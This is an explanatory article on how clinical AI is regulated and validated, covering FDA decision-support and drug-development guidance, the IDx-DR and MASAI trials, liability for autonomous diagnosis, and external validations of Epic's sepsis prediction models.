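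The same approach applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. At the town hall, the FDA official said that software using one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. A fluent explanation might not be enough. If a language model generates the explanation after choosing a treatment, developers should check that it reflects what influenced the choice.

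The criterion concerns what clinicians are able to review, but a busy doctor can still accept a recommendation without opening the explanation. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it doesn't specify which tests would be adequate. Only a test with clinicians can show whether an explanation improves their decisions.

### Why images are different

The input criterion applies no matter how little the software influences the decision. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If the program also measures something in the image, it becomes a regulated device, even if the radiologist still revises the summary.

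The IMDRF's grid and American law can therefore treat the same task very differently. The IMDRF's lowest category, category I, includes software that counts cells in images of body fluids. The FDA lists similar software, which identifies patients with low white blood cell counts, among the devices on which it intends to focus its oversight.

A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. It treats five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but not vital signs taken at separate appointments.

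The FDA oversees image-reading software whether it diagnoses alone or assists a radiologist, although developers need different trials for the two roles. The agency explains this partly by history, since it has regulated products that analyse images and signals as devices for many years. A practical argument for the rule is that a clinician who sees only the software's measurement of a tumour may have no way to notice if it is wrong. But advice based on an image is not always harder to check. A radiologist can look at the same scan, while a doctor who sees a risk score cannot repeat the statistical analysis behind it.

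The FDA can regulate software as a device even if it doesn't analyse images or signals. One of its examples is software that uses a radiologist's reported findings and other patient information to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The software doesn't analyse the scan itself, but it is a device because it gives a specific and urgent direction.

### Criticisms of the 2026 guidance

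Gonzalez and Newberger say it was unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment first. The FDA accepts comments on the guidance at any time, but says it may not act on them until it next revises the document. Commenting afterwards is a weak substitute for consultation, especially for developers who must decide now whether to seek clearance.

They also question why the FDA did not simply interpret the recommendation criterion more broadly, which would have had the same immediate result for developers. Enforcement discretion lets the FDA change its mind if single recommendations turn out to harm patients. This makes investment less certain for developers, but it seems a reasonable precaution while the agency has little experience with the new policy.

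Their most serious concern is that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly. The FDA's position offers some protection, because the software must still use medical information whose relevance rests on well-understood and accepted sources, and the FDA recommends that developers describe the results of their clinical studies. The health secretary can also bring software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and a chance to comment.

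None of this requires an independent check of the model before doctors use it. A developer could accurately describe a small or badly designed study, and the clinician would have to recognise its weaknesses. A hospital that buys software outside FDA oversight should therefore validate it on its own patients, and should not treat the absence of FDA review as evidence that the risk is low.

Cooley criticises the guidance from the opposite direction. It argues that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, before smartphones were widely used. This is a fair criticism of the FDA's evidence, but it does not show that the concern is wrong. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues also described errors of omission. The FDA says developers of software that gives urgent advice should remain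 subject to device law. It has not prohibited such advice, and its position is easier to defend than a ban would be.

### Model influence in drug development

The FDA takes a different approach to AI that helps answer questions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a framework for this use of AI. The FDA had experience with more than 500 drug submissions that included AI components when it drafted the framework, according to an FDA announcement. The framework does not cover drug discovery or office tasks that do not affect patients, drug quality or study results.

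The company developing the drug, called the sponsor, first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then assesses model risk, which combines two factors:

- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes relative to the other evidence on the question.
- Decision consequence is how significant the harm from a wrong answer would be, taking into account both its severity and its probability.

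The sponsor assesses decision consequence, the harm a wrong decision could cause, without considering how it uses the model. That harm is the same whether the decision came from a model, a laboratory test or a doctor. Adding evidence from other sources can therefore reduce model influence but not decision consequence.

In the first of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results. These participants would go home with outpatient monitoring. The model alone would determine who stays in hospital.

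Drug B is an injectable drug that comes in vials containing several doses. An AI system examines images of every vial to check the fill level. Before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of its vials.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Separate measurements on a sample from each batch |
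| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The second example shows that other evidence can limit a model's influence even if no person reviews each output. A doctor who approved the Drug A model's list without seeing anything else would add no evidence, so the model's influence would still be high. It would be lower if the doctor examined each participant before discharge. Assessing model influence is therefore more useful than asking whether a human is involved.

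But the FDA's low rating for Drug B depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50 of them. If a fault underfills 5% of the vials, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one underfilled vial. If it underfills only ten vials, the chance is about 5%. The sample is a good check on widespread faults, but the manufacturer relies almost entirely on the AI system to catch isolated ones. A sponsor should therefore assess model influence separately for each type of error that matters.

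### How the evidence changes with the risk

The FDA does not say what evidence Drug A and Drug B would each need. It says generally that sponsors should hold high-risk models to stricter performance standards and describe those models in more detail. For some low-risk models, it may ask for only minimal information about the model, its data and its training. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more. The list includes how the sponsor kept test data independent of the data used to build the model, how well the test data match the intended use, and how uncertain the predictions are.

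For Drug A, the most important figure would be the share of dangerous reactions that the model misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, the sponsor would need to test the model on at least 59 participants who had the reaction, even if it missed none of them. A model that misses 5% of reactions would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 59. If 2% of participants have the reaction, the sponsor would need to test the model on about 3,000 people, far more than many drug trials enroll.

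For Drug B, the manufacturer can deliberately underfill several hundred vials and see how many the system catches. It can also compare the system's results with the sample measurements in every batch. The standard would probably be less strict than for Drug A, and the evidence is far easier to collect.

If the evidence for a model is too weak, the FDA suggests that the sponsor reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously, collect more development data, add controls, or change the modelling approach. If none of these works, the sponsor has to revise or abandon the proposed use. The sponsor of Drug A might repeat the laboratory tests six hours after the dose and keep people in hospital if their results show a worrying change. The model would then be one of two checks, so the sponsor could justify using it with less evidence than if the model decided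 alone.

If a person works with the model, the FDA says sponsors should evaluate the "human-AI team" as well as the model on its own. This is more explicit than anything in the decision support guidance. If doctors used the Drug A predictions, the sponsor would have to test the doctors' final decisions about who goes home.

Performance can also change after approval, particularly in manufacturing. If the manufacturer of Drug B switches to a different type of glass, the images may no longer resemble those in the original tests. The FDA recommends monitoring the model throughout its use and deciding in advance what should trigger a new test.

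The framework was still a draft in March 2026, when the FDA's page for *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) marked it "Not for implementation". There is no sign of a final version since then. Sponsors can use the draft to prepare for discussions with the FDA, but it is not settled policy.

### A proposed scale for generative AI

The FDA may soon grade generative AI devices partly by their autonomy. On 18 August 2026, it announced a discussion paper with a possible framework for assessing their risk (FDA, 2026). The framework has two axes, the degree of autonomy and the potential harm from an incorrect output (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The devices range from those that only provide a health risk score to those that prescribe medication by themselves.

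The first axis matches the difference between advising and deciding more closely than the IMDRF's columns or model influence do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks the FDA to refine it. The approach is only a basis for discussion for now, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft guidance nor a policy proposal.

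The FDA is considering several ways to test whether a device performs as well in care as it did in development. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists four: reviewing the device's responses to past patient information, running it without letting its output affect care, having clinicians review its output, and conducting a clinical study. The choice of method could depend on the risk. The second method measures only the device's stand-alone performance.

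A device's role can also change during a conversation. A chatbot might start by explaining what a blood pressure reading means and end by telling the patient to double a dose. Mondaq reports that the FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk across realistic conversations, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output any less directive. A patient given a specific dose may well take it without consulting a doctor.

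## Image-reading AI that diagnoses alone and AI that assists a reader

If image-reading software diagnoses alone, its maker has to show that it is accurate in the clinics that will use it. If it assists a radiologist, the maker has to show that radiologists do better with it than without it. An American eye test and a Swedish breast screening trial are good examples.

### An eye test with no eye specialist

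Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. Treatment works best when it starts early. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to test for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. A member of staff photographs both eyes and uploads the images, and the software returns a result within minutes. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist; if not, the patient should be tested again in a year (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). The software can also report that the images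 are too poor to use.

The software makes the diagnosis, because no specialist looks at the photographs and most primary care doctors have nothing to compare its result with. If we ask what happens when the doctor does nothing, the software only advises, since a doctor still has to make the referral. But in a clinic that refers every positive patient, the software also determines the referral.

### The pivotal trial

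Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The company paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. From January to July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For 852 of them, an independent reading centre could determine whether they had more than mild disease.

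| IDx-DR result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result because of poor images | 10 | 23 |

The software gave a result for 819 of the 852, or 96.1%. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. These figures differ slightly from those calculated from the raw counts because they were statistically adjusted, mainly to account for the researchers' decision partway through the trial to recruit more people with poorly controlled diabetes.

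The people who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. No specialist will later notice a badly framed image, so the system's accuracy depends partly on the photographer's skill. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop from that figure partly to the novice photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard.

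That standard came from a reading centre in Wisconsin. Professional photographers used a different camera to capture more than twice as much of the retina, and also took scans that measure its thickness. Three experts graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. If they had graded the software's photographs, they could have missed the same disease it did. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, of whom the experts could identify only 6 from photographs, while the software flagged 16.

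The company also fixed the software's threshold before the trial, and an outside contractor blocked the company's access to the system until the data were final. When software works alone, the threshold is the decision rule. A developer who could move it after the trial could fit it to the results, trading sensitivity for specificity until both looked acceptable.

The company had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance. Both results exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The formal test required only ruling out a sensitivity below 75%.

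Clinics also need a plan for patients who get no result from the system. If a clinic did nothing about these patients, it would find 173 of the 208 people with disease, or 83%. If it referred them all, it would find 183, or 88%, but it would also make 23 more unnecessary referrals. In the summary of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the FDA tells clinics to retest or refer these patients immediately.

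Most of the 25 missed cases were less serious. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The FDA also took into account that retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next test offers another chance to find it, as long as the patient comes back.

The software does not test for other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result for retinopathy. A specialist examining them might well have noticed the enlarged cup. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the test does not screen for glaucoma.

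Of the people with a result, 24% had more than mild disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had more than mild disease, about half of the referrals would be unnecessary at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### IDx-DR in routine use

Later studies have found that many more patients can leave without a result. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% received a diagnosis. Staff could not photograph 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the remaining 26.1%.

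The German researchers did not use eye drops to widen the pupils or let staff retake an image that the software had rejected, but the American trial allowed both. About 65% of the American trial's participants succeeded at the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany, so the retakes and drops probably account for much of the difference. A clinic that skips these steps to save time is unlikely to reach the 96.1%.

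The German version sorts patients into four grades, from no disease to severe disease. Among patients who received a grade, it overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%, compared with an eye specialist's examination. Some of these errors would not change a referral, because mild disease falls below the American threshold. Specialists can miss disease when they examine an eye directly, but that is unlikely to explain all the overestimates, because specialists who graded the same photographs as the software judged that it had overestimated the severity in 43.6% of patients.

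In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, 209 of 1,350 patients (about 15%) had images that were too poor to use. Two retinal specialists agreed with the screening software on all 795 patients it had cleared. But they reviewed the same images the software had used, so they could not have found disease outside those images.

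The choice of reference standard can change the apparent accuracy even when the software's output stays the same. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% under one retinopathy grading system and 68% under another. Before comparing two products by their published sensitivities, a hospital needs to check that the studies used the same criteria for disease.

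### Testing radiologists with and without AI

Developers often test assistive software with a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which a group of radiologists judges the same images with and without AI, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Because the images are the same, any improvement can't be due to easier images. The analysis has to account for chance in which images and readers were selected. Otherwise, a few radiologists who benefit unusually from the software could make its value seem more certain than it is.

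*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study that compared how well readers interpreted mammograms with and without AI. With AI, their discrimination rose from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time was about the same, at 149 seconds per case with AI and 146 without. In a separate comparison, the same model working alone did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, but that comparison could not have shown how much the model would help radiologists who used it.

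Reader studies are much cheaper than trials in clinics, but their conditions are artificial. No patient depends on the answer, and the images usually include far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. A specificity of 77% means the readers wrongly suspected cancer in 23% of the healthy cases, compared with 1.5% in the Swedish screening trial. According to the same recommendations, AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but only matched radiologists' decisions in ordinary screening. A small gain in a reader study is therefore a reason to run a trial in practice but cannot replace one.

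### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomised 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

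Transpara therefore decided how many radiologists would read each examination, but only informed their decision about whether the woman might have cancer.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the readers missed, so the rate reflects how well the software and radiologists perform together. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines their figures with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

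| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI. If workload means the number of readings, about one examination in eight was still read twice.

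The researchers designed the trial to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a 20% increase but does not show a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

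The increase in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help settle this.

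MASAI is still much better evidence than a reader study, because it measured what happened to women when radiologists used the software in their normal work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in an early safety check of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

However, the trial cannot show whether readers found the additional cancers because the software advised them, because it sent the riskiest examinations to two readers, or both. To find out, researchers would need another group in which the software chose the number of readers but gave them no advice.

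A new version of the software can also change the decision rule, even if the threshold stays at 10. In the comparison of versions, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. That looks like an improvement, but another update could raise that share. Before installing an update, a screening programme should check how many readers each of its old examinations would get under the new scores.

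*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that divided the work differently. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could not remove a case they had chosen. This design keeps the radiologists' initial readings independent of the AI, but it doesn't save them time the way MASAI's does.

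### Whether autonomous AI is easier to validate

In an interview published by Digital Diagnostics, the company behind LumineticsCore, Abràmoff said he chose autonomous AI because he did not think the many assistive systems he had seen were solving healthcare's main problems, such as high costs and poor access. In his slides for *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience*, he writes that a clinician using assistive AI makes the decision and is liable for it, while the creator of an autonomous AI is liable for the decisions the computer makes.

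If no clinician can change the software's diagnosis, its stand-alone performance is also the performance that patients get. The developer does not need to know how many of the software's errors clinicians will catch or how many of its correct results they will ignore. An assistive system's results may hold only for the clinicians who took part in the trial. Holding someone to account is also easier if the developer cannot blame the clinician for misreading the software's advice.

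Much of the difference in size and length between the two main trials has nothing to do with whether the AI diagnoses alone. The IDx-DR trial needed 900 people and seven months of enrolment, while MASAI needed over 100,000 women and about two years of follow-up. Retinopathy is far more common among people with diabetes than breast cancer is among women being screened, and the IDx-DR trial measured only accuracy. A trial of whether the eye test prevents blindness would also have to be large and long.

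The best direct evidence for the argument is a small study in the FDA's summary. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. The software could analyse 235 of the 240 sets of images. For 23 of the 24 people it gave the same result every time, and for the other person, one result differed.

The German study is the main evidence against it. One nurse failed to obtain images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%, while a medical student obtained them from everyone. The student's share of unusable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. The operators saw different patients, so skill may not explain all of the difference between them. Still, autonomous software has users, and their work affects how many patients get an answer. Their work may have less effect on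 which answer patients get, but 24 people are too few to be sure. The FDA requires makers of such software to test for variation between users and between cameras, and to provide training.

Another objection is that autonomous systems give up the continual feedback that clinicians would provide after launch, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out. A radiologist who keeps disagreeing with an assistive system may reveal a fault that nobody would notice in an autonomous one. Autonomous AI may therefore be harder to monitor, even if it is easier to validate before launch. A clinic could replace some of the lost feedback by having a specialist review a random sample of negative results.

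Abràmoff's slides also describe the system as proven to have no racial or ethnic bias, which is more than the trial can support. The trial found no significant differences by race, but it could easily have missed a real one. Only 198 people with disease received a result, and only 12 of the 819 people in the main analysis were Asian.

Critics of clinician review give Abràmoff some support. According to Michigan Law, the legal scholar Nicholson Price believes the clinicians who are supposed to check AI are often unavailable or ineffective. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) finds little evidence that having clinicians review every case improves overall performance. It proposes that AI decide some cases alone and advise on the rest. MASAI offers some support for this division, although a radiologist still read every examination.

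On balance, the argument holds for a narrow diagnosis with a good reference standard and a fixed way of collecting images. It does not show that autonomous AI is better for patients, because a system can be easy to test and still miss conditions that a specialist would find.

### Three billing categories

The AMA's billing system classifies software by its output. Its revised definitions, from May 2026, are:

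- Assistive software provides relevant data without producing a score or a conclusion, and a clinician must interpret the data.
- Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but not an independent interpretation.
- Autonomous software produces its own interpretation without a clinician's involvement at the time.

Under the categories, if augmentative software produces a score that corresponds to a measure doctors already use, the developer should show that the two are equivalent. If the score is new, the developer should show that it affects how doctors manage patients. The second requirement fits the Utrecht studies, where an accurate risk score at first did not benefit patients.

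AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), since revised, gives AI retinal imaging (code 92229) as its example of an autonomous service. This test seems closest to level I of the autonomous category, where a doctor must still decide whether to carry out the recommendation. The revised version adds that doctors should review how level III software, which acts unless they intervene, performs over several cases.

"Autonomous" therefore refers to who interprets the data, and a doctor may still decide the treatment. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that wrote the categories, told the AMA that autonomous devices will remain under the judgement of the "prudent physician". The categories don't clearly cover the choice in MASAI between one reader and two, which affects the patient but is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment.

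AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes that use these categories, up from one in 2021.

### Who is liable for a wrong reading

Abràmoff argues that a primary care doctor who uses his system has in effect outsourced the eye examination, so its creator should be liable for the result. His company took this position early, and he told a virtual AMA meeting that it is now AMA policy, as Robeznieks reports in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*. The company accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

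*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and his co-authors would hold an AI's creators liable only when clinics use the product properly and as its label directs. The American label for IDx-DR covers one model of camera. A clinic that used another camera, or ignored patients for whom the system gave no result, could itself be responsible for any resulting harm. The same review found no agreement in the legal literature on who should be liable.

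*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, describes two situations in which doctors might be liable: ignoring a system that correctly recommends standard care, and following one that wrongly recommends non-standard care. Mock jurors in experiments often excused the doctor in the second situation. According to the article, developers could also be sued for poor validation, such as testing a system on its training data, but only court decisions will settle these questions of liability.

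According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible when AI is assistive. The paper warns that doctors may also be sued for ignoring a tool that has become standard, which could push them to defer to it. That would be bad for validation as well as for doctors, because the value of an assistive system depends on clinicians overriding it when it is wrong, and they are less likely to do so if agreeing is legally safer.

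### Newer autonomous systems

Other companies have followed IDx-DR's approach. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective trials of AEYE-DS, another autonomous eye test, in more than 1,200 patients. Like the IDx-DR trial, these trials used experts at a reading centre as the reference standard. Many of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

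The maker of LumineticsCore has also developed LumineticsGo, a version for a handheld camera. It uses one image per eye instead of two, and the images have less contrast and cover a smaller area of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023. Running a new trial was the right approach, because the 2017 results depended on the original camera as much as on the software.

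European regulators have approved ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and sends the rest to one. Its validation should concentrate on the X-rays it reports as normal, because if one of them is actually abnormal, nobody else might look at it. Sending a normal X-ray to a radiologist by mistake only adds a few minutes of work.

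## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, develops over hours, and treatment works better the sooner it starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. A trial of sepsis alerts therefore needs to measure whether the software or the clinicians detected sepsis first, which is unnecessary in a trial of radiologists and image-reading software because both look at the same finished images.

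Hundreds of American hospitals use software that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. The FDA treats software that gives such urgent warnings as a device, but the alerts are still advice, because a clinician must order any treatment. Even an accurate alert is useless if the clinician has already begun treatment or has stopped reading alerts.

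### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model's discrimination was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalizations. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), but the model caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find each true case (6,971 / 843 = 8.3), compared with about 15 if they had picked patients at random.

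Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. If the alert could have helped only these patients, staff would have examined 38 patients for each one who might have benefited.

Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

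### Advice that arrives too late

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the same model in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They varied only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
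| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians were counted as having begun to act when they ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they did so before the patient met the formal criteria. Among patients flagged before clinicians began to act, 5% had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so these alerts were no better than choosing patients at random.

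Advice is valuable only if it changes what somebody does. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, a correct alert at one o'clock doesn't help the patient, though an accuracy test still counts it as a success. The alert also interrupts the doctor. In the threshold formula, the benefit B is zero and the harm H is small but above zero, so no probability of sepsis is high enough to justify the alert.

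Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model they built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, the simple model's discrimination fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the drop in Epic's model therefore came from having less information early in the stay, and some probably came from losing the clues in clinicians' orders. A hospital could not safely replace its clinicians with such a model, because the model would no longer have their orders as inputs.

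A lactate test doesn't prove that the doctor has recognised sepsis. The doctor may have ordered it to check for sepsis, and an alert soon afterwards could still speed up the antibiotics. When the researchers counted all predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including those made after a lactate test, discrimination was still only 0.55.

Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of its positive effects, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review. A study of accuracy can't rule out such effects. A weak model might still help if it prompts a hospital to organise its care better, but then the hospital should test whether it needs the model.

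### The current version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The threshold in each system was set so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

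| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits per sepsis case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version did better than the original in all four systems. At the same 60% sensitivity, the original would have flagged 7 to 14 visits per case. The new version also passed the test that the original failed at Michigan, with discrimination still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

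The model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at Michigan than anywhere else, but its correct alerts there were typically seven hours ahead of the clinicians. At Emory it was much more accurate but only about an hour and a half ahead. These lead times include only patients whose sepsis the model caught.

The two rows on alert burden differ because the model scores each patient every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for the same person. Eight flagged visits per case may be manageable if the response is to put the patient on a watchlist. But if a nurse has to spend five minutes assessing the patient after each alert, 35 alerts per case would mean almost three hours of work to find one case, and the threshold would still miss 40% of cases. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but, as Wong and colleagues point out, cannot make the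 alerts more accurate.

A hospital can't use another hospital's threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria during that time, so the researchers excluded them. A model that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

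The study's definition of sepsis is also a problem, because it counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. This leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert that prompts a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics can help make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, and because the old version had already been sending alerts.

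A sepsis alert can also come before a patient meets the developer's definition of sepsis but after a doctor would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the criteria that the second version of Epic's model was trained to predict. Clinicians on a busy ward may notice less than clinicians reading a case summary.

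Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduces deaths.

### TREWS and the clinicians who responded quickly

Researchers at Johns Hopkins have studied patient outcomes with their Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Adams and colleagues, who published the study in 2022, analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Limiting the analysis to these patients partly avoids the problem of late alerts. Patients did better, and fewer died, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

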